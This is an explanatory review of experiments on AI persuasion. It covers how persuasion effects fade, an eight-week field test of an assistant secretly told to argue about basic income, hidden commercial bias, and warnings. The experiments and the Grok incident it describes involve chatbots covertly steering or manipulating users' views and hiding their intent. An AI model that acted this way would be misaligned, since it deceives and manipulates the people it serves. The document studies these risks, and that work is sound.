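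The two studies that found no fading after two weeks provide limited evidence that the effects kept their full strength. The one on moral judgments analysed only about 50 people, and its follow-up result was barely significant (P = 0.043). The one on intellectual humility had 400 participants, but its confidence interval is wide enough that the effect could have halved. A larger experiment with 1,968 people, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations with GPT-4 made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days.

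### Why the decay seems to slow down

The two rounds of GPT-4o conversations in Britain kept an average of 39% of their effect after a month. Suppose the effect went on shrinking to 39% of its size every month. After ten months, the share left would be

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008,

which is less than a hundredth of one percent. An effect of 12.9 points would have fallen to about 0.001 points, which no survey could detect.

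When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect was still 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). That is 14% of the immediate effect, and the lower end of the interval is 3% of it. Both are more than would remain if the effect had decayed at a constant rate. Some participants had talked to the AI only five months earlier, but this can't explain the difference, since constant decay would leave only 0.9% of the immediate effect even after five months.

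If the newer conversations also kept 39% of their effect after one month, the effect shrank by 61% in that month and then by only about 11% a month over the next nine. This pattern could arise if some people forget the arguments within days while others settle on a new view. The average effect would then fall quickly at first and more slowly later, as people who had settled came to account for most of the remaining effect. For example, if 14% of the effect were permanent and the rest shrank to 29% of its size each month, 39% would remain after one month and 14% after ten. But an effect that was still slowly shrinking at ten months would fit the same two measurements.

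The one-month and ten-month figures also come from different people and models. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, while the ten-month figure comes from six mostly newer models, whose conversations lasted longer and changed opinions more. More than 39% of the effect of those conversations may have remained after a month. Starting from Chen and colleagues' 57% at five weeks, decay at a constant rate would leave 0.7% after ten months, well below 14%. Starting from 75%, the top of their plausible range, it would leave about 8%, which is compatible with the re-survey results. Slowing decay is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would require surveying the same people several times after the same conversations.

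### Why conspiracy beliefs may last longer

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and a believer may hold it because of a few specific pieces of evidence. If a chatbot shows that one of them is wrong, the believer loses a reason and may not find another. An opinion on the minimum wage depends on weighing many considerations, so someone can accept a chatbot's argument about job losses, forget it, and return to the considerations that mattered to them before.

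Costello and colleagues' participants may also have thought harder about what they read, because they had just written out their own evidence and GPT-4 Turbo replied specifically to it. Psychologists have generally found that changes in attitude last longer when people evaluate the arguments carefully. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogues, and the debunking effect survived most of the changes, but the experiment was designed to explain why the dialogues reduce belief, not why the reduction lasts.

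How long an effect lasts could depend as much on what people hear afterwards. Voters keep hearing arguments from both sides of a policy debate, whereas someone who has given up an obscure conspiracy theory may rarely hear it defended again. Beliefs about conspiracies can change again when someone does argue the other way. In the 2026 experiments where models promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief. If this explanation is right, the effects of debunking should fade faster for theories that stay in the news, such as fraud in the 2020 US election.

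None of these explanations has been tested directly. The conspiracy and policy studies differ in their participants, models and questions as well as their subjects, so the difference in how long the effects lasted may not come from the subject at all. Like the conspiracy study, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a lasting reduction in belief. It is a report by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

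### Human persuasion fades too

Chen and colleagues' video of a teacher kept 56% of its effect after five weeks, almost exactly the same share as the chatbot. In the longer re-survey, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9). *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites earlier research in which the effects of single conversations between human Democrats and Republicans had faded by a three-month follow-up.

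The 14% and 5% figures don't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, 1.0 point would have remained, which is well inside the interval. The re-survey is evidence against AI's effects being unusually short-lived. Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect short-lived effects, because the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less time to think of objections.

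AI was still more persuasive than the humans at the follow-up, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). These results don't show how durable human persuasion can be at its best, because the human persuaders could only type to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes.

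### How missing participants can bias the figures

In the larger follow-ups that report a figure, between 14% and 34% of participants did not return. This biases the estimate if the remaining effect on them differs from the effect on those who returned. For example, if a conversation still has an effect of 6 points on the 70% who return and 2 points on the 30% who don't, the survey will show 6 points, while the true average is 4.8.

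As with dropout during an experiment, the bias is worse if different kinds of people leave the treated and control groups. Equal return rates are reassuring but do not rule this out, because people can leave both groups at the same rate for different reasons. One of the journal's reviewers had a related concern about *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that people willing to continue may also be more receptive to language models.

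As a severe check, Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up survey had gone back to their original view. Their two-month effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate one. The same assumption would lower Chen and colleagues' retention from 57% to about 37%, and the AI's retention in the September re-survey from 14% to about 10%. The effects probably faded less than this assumption implies, because people skip surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions.

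Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned for the follow-up at similar rates. AI's lead also held when they reweighted the sample and calculated bounds for selective dropout. But they had not preregistered the follow-up, so there is less protection against a favourable choice of analysis than in the original experiments.

### Whether participants were only pleasing the researchers

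Some participants may have changed their answers without changing their minds. They can usually tell which side the chatbot is on, and some may shift their answers that way because they think the researchers want them to. A control group that talks about cats has no such cue, so the resulting difference between the groups would look like persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues reply that a wish to please the researchers can hardly explain effects lasting for months, because ten months later participants would have to remember which side the chatbot had taken and still want to oblige. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were sincere, but a much weaker one for the 11 points that disappeared, because the effect of politeness would also fade. Real opinion change can fade too, so the decay alone cannot show how much of the immediate effect was sincere.

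Politeness is unlikely to account for most of the effect. People who talked to human persuaders had the same reason to please the researchers, but their views changed much less than those of people who talked to AI. Chen and colleagues' video had nearly the same immediate effect as their chatbot and faded at the same rate, although viewers had no conversation partner to be polite to. The effect on conspiracy beliefs is the hardest to explain as politeness, since it was large and did not noticeably shrink in two months.

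### Whether "rapid decay" is a fair summary

AI's effect on opinions about policies and candidates shrinks by roughly 40% to 65% in the first month or so. "Rapid decay" is a fair description of that drop, but it is misleading if it suggests that nothing remains or that AI persuasion fades faster than human persuasion. Effects on conspiracy beliefs have not decayed rapidly, as far as anyone has measured.

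How much the fading matters depends on when a campaign needs the effect. After five weeks, Chen and colleagues' chatbot still shifted views on immigration policy by 5.2 points. In the US presidential race, about a third of the initial effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai take this as evidence that the first shifts were not merely volatile, but it amounted to only about 1 point, roughly the effect of the 2016 campaign advertisements immediately after viewing. In either case, a single conversation held ten months before an election would do little for a campaign unless something renewed its effect.

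Fading matters less when a campaign asks for something people can do immediately. In the revised version of the paper on expert persuaders, Claude raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. When participants received another £1 about 4.5 months later, neither effect was detectable. The charity had already received the first donations by then, though it would have needed to ask again to get more.

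## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

In nearly all of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. People usually ask chatbots for things like planning a trip or fixing code, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its arguments into those conversations. xAI's chatbot Grok did this conspicuously in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a more discreet approach in a field experiment. Over eight weeks, the covert persuasion moved opinion about a tenth as far as a single openly persuasive conversation did.

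### A hidden instruction in an everyday assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences from it. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless participants switched to Claude Sonnet 5.

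For four weeks, participants earned money for using the assistant on tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Velez and colleagues wanted them to be familiar with it, as people are with a commercial assistant, before it began arguing about the main topic. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of the active users to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to every person.

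- In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without that instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey in which a chatbot argued directly against their view.

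The assistant's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked these additions, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

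In the final survey, which 81% of each group answered, participants gave their views on basic income before and after a chat. The covert effect comes from comparing the covert group's first answers with those of the other two groups combined, because neither of those groups had yet been exposed to the persuasion. The overt effect comes from comparing the overt group's second answers with those of the control group, which had just chatted about autumn.

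### Why basic income should have been easy

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because they expected people to be persuadable on it. American politicians have paid it little attention, so many voters have no settled opinion on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas.

Economic topics also fit naturally into everyday conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%, so an assistant covertly trying to change users' views on abortion would rarely have had an opportunity.

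Basic income is also a realistic topic, because AI companies have an interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies the policy as a response to job losses from AI.

### One percentage point against twenty-one

The table gives both effects, with 95% confidence intervals where the study reports them. Positive numbers mean movement toward the side the chatbot argued.

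| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect of 0.05 points is about the same as the 0.049 points by which the 2016 campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability.

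The effect is statistically significant by the preregistered one-sided test, which checks only for movement toward the assistant's side (P = 0.025), but borderline by the usual two-sided standard. The yes-or-no result is weaker. Its interval includes zero, so the experiment did not establish that covert persuasion gained votes for either side in a hypothetical ballot on basic income. That measure is less precise, partly because it uses one question instead of three. The researchers also chose how to divide the answers into yes and no after preregistration.

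Even at the upper limits of 0.069 SD or 3.7 percentage points, the covert effect would be less than a fifth of the overt effect. The data are compatible with no covert effect or a small one, but not with one close to the overt effect.

The researchers also asked one of the basic income questions in seven weekly surveys and detected no effect in any of them. The estimates did not grow over time, but there was little early exposure to build on, because most participants had not seen any mention of basic income after five weeks.

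### How rarely the subject came up

A covert persuader has to wait for a suitable opening. People in the covert group each had about 65 conversations during the experiment, and the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the home page's daily digest and, a week later, suggested economic and financial topics for conversation. Participants in all groups saw these features, so they did not bias the comparison. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic. At the earlier pace, reaching that level would have taken about 11 more weeks.

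The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, and it didn't use most of them. The subject came up in only 11% of conversations in which a participant wrote something that could have led to it. An assistant that raised it more often would have reached more people, but its remarks would also have been easier to notice.

Some arguments are also harder to slip in than others. A remark that basic income might help people who lose their jobs fits into a conversation about automation, but a warning against a policy that nobody has mentioned is more awkward. The assistant often began such warnings by acknowledging the policy's benefits. In the covert conversations, supporters, who received arguments against basic income, moved by 0.022 SD, and opponents moved by 0.057. Supporters moved further than opponents in the overt conversations (0.42 against 0.22), so they weren't simply harder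 to persuade.

### How little it moved the people it reached

The 0.034 SD estimate is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the argument. To test whether the average was small because exposure was rare, the researchers estimated the effect on people who did encounter it.

They could not just compare participants who met the argument with those who didn't. People who ask a chatbot about layoffs and rent may differ in their views on basic income from people who ask about recipes. The standard solution, which *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* sets out for online programmes that some participants do not follow, keeps the randomized comparison and divides the average into two parts:

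average effect = (share exposed × effect on the exposed) + (share not exposed × effect on the rest).

If the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw the argument, the second part is zero. The effect on people who did see it is then the average effect divided by the share who saw it.

Velez and colleagues counted people as exposed if the assistant had argued its assigned side to them at least once. This is stricter than counting any mention, because some mentions were neutral or hedged. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share exposed by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives about 0.067 SD, or 0.068 SD with unrounded figures (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136).

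Rarity explains only part of why the covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one. Only 51% of participants were exposed to covert persuasion, which accounts for a factor of about 2. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from its weaker effect on those it reached. If exposed people had moved as far as the overt group, by about 0.36 SD, the average effect would have been 0.18 SD, more than five times the actual figure.

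The calculation holds only if neutral and hedged mentions had no effect. If they also persuaded people, the treatment reached more people than the calculation counts, and the effect per person reached was even smaller. Dividing by the 60% who encountered any mention would give roughly 0.06 SD.

The covert persuasion may have been weak partly because it involved so little text. In covert conversations that raised basic income, the assistant's sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. A participant who saw three typical covert passages would have read about 160 such words in eight weeks. Participants were also thinking about something else when the passages appeared, and their silent objections would usually have gone unanswered, whereas the chatbot could respond to objections in the overt conversation.

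Fading is another likely reason the covert effect was smaller. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while some covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before they answered. Among them, the average covert effect was 0.099 SD, and the exposed-only estimate was 0.14 SD, which is about two-fifths of the overt effect. Widening the window to seven days lowered the exposed-only estimate to 0.087 SD. Velez and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, and people who used the assistant just before the survey may differ from the rest. Still, the pattern fits the decay in earlier experiments.

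More exposure did not measurably increase persuasion. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would raise basic income. In the covert group, the third of people with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but the covert effect was no larger among people with higher predictions. This is only weak evidence that repetition is useless. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the test would probably have missed a difference that small.

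The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, direct conversations with DeepSeek moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 SD, and those with Claude moved it by 0.82 SD. Chen and colleagues had also found Claude models the most persuasive in their benchmark.

### Hidden bias on a subject already under discussion

Covert instructions had a larger effect when the conversation was already about the subject they targeted. In the third of the four introductory weeks, Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account.

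The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240), about five times the covert effect on basic income. The researchers had not preregistered this test. Most of the change was in two beliefs, that heavy use harms young people and that scientists agree social media is harmful. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer detectable.

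Other studies have found that hidden bias shifts users' views when they are already discussing the subject. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a steered model moved 3.5 percentage points toward its position, while the same models had no detectable effect without steering. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments in which people wrote essays on questions such as the death penalty while a biased AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their views ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward that position.

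The small effect on basic income is therefore weak evidence about how much a biased chatbot sways people who ask it about the issue it is biased on. It is better evidence about a chatbot that has to raise the issue itself, as it would usually have to with political issues, since few chatbot conversations are about politics.

### What users noticed

On average, the covert group agreed slightly more strongly than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (0.120 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.113 SD each). These differences amount to 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and all four were only just significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions.

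Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers. The evidence for this is mixed, because the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to stay even if they had become wary, so the message counts can't show what unpaid users would have done.

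People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated the chat about autumn. That difference is about 12 times the corresponding figure for the covert assistant, but the overt chatbot was also about ten times as persuasive, so the covert assistant was roughly as noticeable relative to how much it persuaded. The comparison is loose because the covert assistant's rating covers weeks of use and the overt chatbot's covers a single chat.

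Arguing more forcefully would probably have made the assistant less pleasant to use. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations in which the assistant had mentioned basic income, and generated new replies to them using the overt instruction. A reward model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. When the overt reply didn't mention basic income, the two scored about the same.

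Shoppers had more trouble noticing covert influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was 61.2% among those who used a chatbot that promoted those books.

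When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of those users reported any bias. Hiding the intent roughly halved the chatbot's influence beyond chance, but the remaining effect was still large and mostly unnoticed. This chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to persuade, because everyone had come to it for a book. It is also easier to influence which of several unfamiliar e-books people take than to influence their opinions about government policy.

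Noticing a chatbot's bias does not necessarily protect people from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss little-known policies and a city budget with GPT-3.5. For some participants, the model had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. About 54% of those who talked to a slanted model recognized the bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two groups.

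Experiments that randomize the warning give better evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it argued with them about economics. The strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Participants who received it argued back more and were less willing to use AI this way again. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions cut the shift in opinion from 12.6 to 6.3 points on a 0–100 scale.

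### Limits in both directions

A determined company might achieve an effect larger than 0.034 SD. The hidden instruction allowed one brief remark per conversation and did not tell the assistant to draw on slanted sources. Velez and colleagues also did not train the models to persuade, although such training can make a chatbot more effective. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the persuasion began, while users of a commercial chatbot may have trusted it for years. The effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant (0.060 SD against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

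Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced opinion change by 48%. If the consent form had reduced it by the same proportion, the covert effect without the form would have been about 0.07 SD. The form probably had less effect, because participants read it weeks before the persuasion began, while Orchinik and Rand's participants saw the warning just before the conversation. The overt group had read the same form, so the form can't easily explain why one conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of remarks.

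Other features made persuasion easier than usual. The payments kept people talking, the new home page steered them toward economics, and the researchers used participants' earlier conversations to refine the instruction until the chatbot brought up basic income often and naturally. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

The experiment tested one issue for eight weeks, so it cannot show what would happen if a company slanted its chatbot's answers on many subjects for years. Small shifts on related questions might add up to a broader change in outlook, but slanting more answers would also give outsiders more chances to detect the bias. It is also unclear how long the covert effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

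## Effect per conversation or cheap scale as the measure of risk

One open conversation about basic income moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert remarks did. But a company could instruct every copy of its chatbot to make such remarks, while few users might stay for an open argument. People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about whether the strength of each conversation's effect matters more than how cheaply AI can reach very large numbers of people.

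### The case for each measure

Experiments are best at measuring the effect per conversation. A developer can estimate it before releasing a model, when nobody knows how many people will use the model or what they will ask. It also limits the model's total effect, because if a conversation changes nobody's mind, having more conversations like it won't either.

The effect per conversation has turned out to be larger than many researchers expected. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, concluded from experiments published in 2025 that AI was a very good but probably not superhuman persuader on the average political issue. The 2026 experiments with champion debaters and canvassers have since contradicted that judgment, at least for text conversations between strangers. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the strongest persuaders in those experiments were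 Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. These models are commercial products, so campaigns can buy access to persuaders that are better than the people they could hire.

In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that AI would be worrying even if it were no more persuasive than people. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people depend on others to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Writing and publishing an argument takes a person time and effort, but a company with a language model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Because few companies can afford to build such models, a handful of them could determine which arguments the public hears.

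The public would hear too much of one side even if every argument were sound and every sponsor sincere. Counting changed minds would miss this harm, because people who never hear the other side may keep the view they have.

McKenna's claim about the cost of entry is too broad. The 24-model experiment showed that small, freely available models can also write persuasive messages. Many groups can therefore afford to produce arguments, but far fewer own an assistant that millions of people already consult.

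### Multiplying the factors

Both sides are describing parts of the same calculation:

people moved = people reached × share who engage × effect × retention.

If the effect is in percentage points on a yes-or-no question, the result is the number of additional supporters.

Suppose the owner of a chatbot with 10 million users adds the covert instruction from Velez and colleagues' experiment. If it again shifts support for a policy by 1 percentage point, it moves 100,000 people. The 1 point is an average over everyone assigned to the covert assistant, so it already accounts for users who never saw an argument.

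Suppose instead that the chatbot argues openly, and 0.5% of users, or 50,000 people, have such a conversation. An effect of 21 points moves 10,500 of them. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the number falls to 4,200. The covert effect would also fade once the remarks stopped, so fading changes which approach moves more people only if the two effects fade at very different rates.

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves out any later fading of the effect. A negative number means people moved away from the chatbot's side.

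| Assumption | Moved by covert persuasion | Moved by open conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100,000 | 10,500 |
| Covert effect anywhere in its 95% confidence interval | −160,000 to 370,000 | 10,500 |
| Open effect anywhere in its 95% confidence interval | 100,000 | 8,450 to 12,450 |
| 0.01% of users have an open conversation | 100,000 | 210 |
| 5% of users have an open conversation | 100,000 | 105,000 |

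Uncertainty about the covert effect matters far more here than uncertainty about the open effect. Open conversations would move more people if the true covert effect were below about 0.1 points, and the yes-or-no result can't rule out an effect that small.

On the experiment's average of three questions, which is a more precise measure, the covert effect was about 9% as large as the open one. Nine percent of 21 points is about 2 points, which would move 200,000 people, with a range from roughly zero to 400,000. Covert persuasion therefore probably moves more people in the starting example.

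That ranking depends on few users having an open conversation. With effects of 1 and 21 points, the totals are equal when one user in 21, or about 4.8%, has such a conversation.

Both totals are also too high for a company that wants everyone to support the same policy, because the chatbots in the experiment argued against whatever each participant already believed. If half of all users already support the policy, only the other half need persuading, and both totals fall by about half.

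### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, which is close to the 0.5% in the example. About 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, while 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Velez and colleagues' platform, about 0.7% of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

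These shares can change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations were about elections or voting and about 10% touched on politics. The share about elections had grown roughly tenfold in six weeks. If 5% of users in the example had an open conversation, the ranking would reverse.

The share of conversations that count as political also depends on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May 2026 by the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics accounted for only about 0.5% of US conversations. It counted conversations mainly about politics, while Anthropic's 5.75% includes any that touched on it. By the newsletter's measure, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. In eight states with primary elections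 in May, the share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later.

Most people who raise politics want information. Nearly half of the political conversations in the newsletter's analysis ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Human campaigns are also more persuasive on ballot measures than in general elections, so voters seem to want advice most in some of the contests where it could influence them most.

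Chatbots also give voting advice in well-known contests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to vote strategically in a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a city council member, Nithya Raman.

These percentages are all shares of conversations, but the multiplication should use a share of people. A commenter on Free Systems objected that one user may start many conversations on the same topic, so the number of conversations overstates the number of people.

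But most people have many conversations, and elections could come up in any of them. If 0.51% of conversations were about elections and they were spread evenly across users, about 5% of people would have had at least one after ten conversations, and 28% after 65, the average for the covert group over eight weeks. Among people who use a chatbot equally often, the share who discussed elections could be as low as 0.5% only if those people discussed nothing else. The starting example therefore probably understates how many people a chatbot could argue with over several weeks.

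The 21-point estimate probably overstates the effect on each voter, because it came from people who were paid to have the conversation. Someone who asks where to vote may not stay for an argument about basic income. Velez and colleagues also expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged with it, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Voters who ask about an unfamiliar judge could be an exception, because they may have no opinion yet.

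### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has told them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and an artificial user, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit. For comparison, they told the models to persuade in some of the conversations. Without that instruction, 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts.

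The study's definition of a persuasion technique was broad. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones, and a chatbot that gives reasons for its advice will often use it. People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and personal testimony. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques and did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed, so this does not show that ordinary chatbot use persuades people.

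Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions, and for models without steering, their confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. The reasons and evidence in everyday answers may not push users in any consistent direction until someone steers the model towards one side.

### Scarce attention and rival campaigns

AI makes text cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read it. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI will have a limited effect on elections partly because messages must compete for attention in a crowded information environment. People are also generally sceptical of political messages and find reasons to dismiss information they disagree with.

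Chen and colleagues' recruitment trials on Meta showed that this is a serious problem for a campaign that has to find its own audience. The owner of a popular assistant has an advantage because its users have already started a conversation, though Velez and colleagues' assistant still had few chances to bring up basic income.

More use would create more opportunities for persuasion, since even a small share of a very large number of conversations can involve many voters. Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to defend their platform by pointing out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw, but many people still thought that a platform with billions of users could influence elections through that 6%.

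Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. Suppose two parties use equally persuasive chatbots and each wins 2% of all voters from the other. Four percent of voters have changed their minds, but the election result is the same. A large effect per conversation and a large audience would then produce no net gain for either side.

Opposing campaigns cancel out only if they have similar reach. A party can answer its rival's chatbot with one of its own, but it can't put its case into an assistant that a company controls. McKenna's worry about concentration applies most strongly to these assistants. If only one widely used assistant were slanted, no opposing campaign would automatically reach the same users in the same conversations. If competing assistants had opposite slants, average opinion might stay the same while their users moved further apart.

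Even a small net effect could decide a close vote. If 1 million of the 5 million voters on a ballot measure use a slanted assistant, a net shift of 1 percentage point among them would move 10,000 people from one side to the other and change the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election, though they expect even smaller effects in a prominent race.

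### Resistance to persuasion

People resist more when they suspect that a chatbot is biased or trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who received no warning, 34% abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who received the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

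The warning made people more resistant to ChatGPT's arguments, even though ChatGPT was defending the consensus view among economists and had instructions to remain truthful. A politician who calls an accurate chatbot biased could therefore make it less useful for correcting mistakes, while a manipulative chatbot that users regard as neutral would not face that resistance.

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings that did not accuse the chatbot of favouring a party cut opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

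Those experiments may understate how much warnings help. Neither had a control group that talked about an unrelated topic, so some of the change in opinion may have occurred without persuasion. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the reported 28% and 48%.

In the example, a 48% reduction would cut the number of people moved by open conversations from 10,500 to about 5,500. That would be useful, but an increase from 0.5% to 5% of users would outweigh it several times over. The lower figure also depends on every user seeing a warning just before the conversation. Covert persuasion would be harder to counter this way, because users would have to remember the warning weeks later while asking about something else.

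### Lost trust as the greater harm

Simon thinks the debate about persuasion misses a larger danger. Governments, politicians, news organisations and social media platforms are adopting AI, and many people already expect this to make those institutions worse. If voters come to believe politicians are using AI to rig elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if AI has changed hardly any votes.

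This loss of trust could occur even if the persuasive effect were zero, so the multiplication does not capture it. Exaggerated claims about AI's power to persuade could therefore do damage themselves. Simon's article is an opinion piece and does not measure how much trust any institution has lost because of AI, so it cannot establish that the loss of trust is greater than the harm from persuasion.

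The experiments on warnings don't settle whether Simon's worry is justified. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant reduction. Neither study reported whether its warnings changed trust in elections or the press, which is what Simon is worried about.

### When one success is enough

The number of people persuaded is a sensible measure of risk for elections, where every vote has the same weight, but a poor one for fraud. Someone who sends a million messages and deceives one person in 100,000 has ten victims. That would shift public opinion by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but the thefts could be worth a great deal of money. Reaching many people cheaply matters more to a fraudster than a high success rate, and the persuasion hardly needs to last, because the victim may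 discover the fraud only after sending the money.

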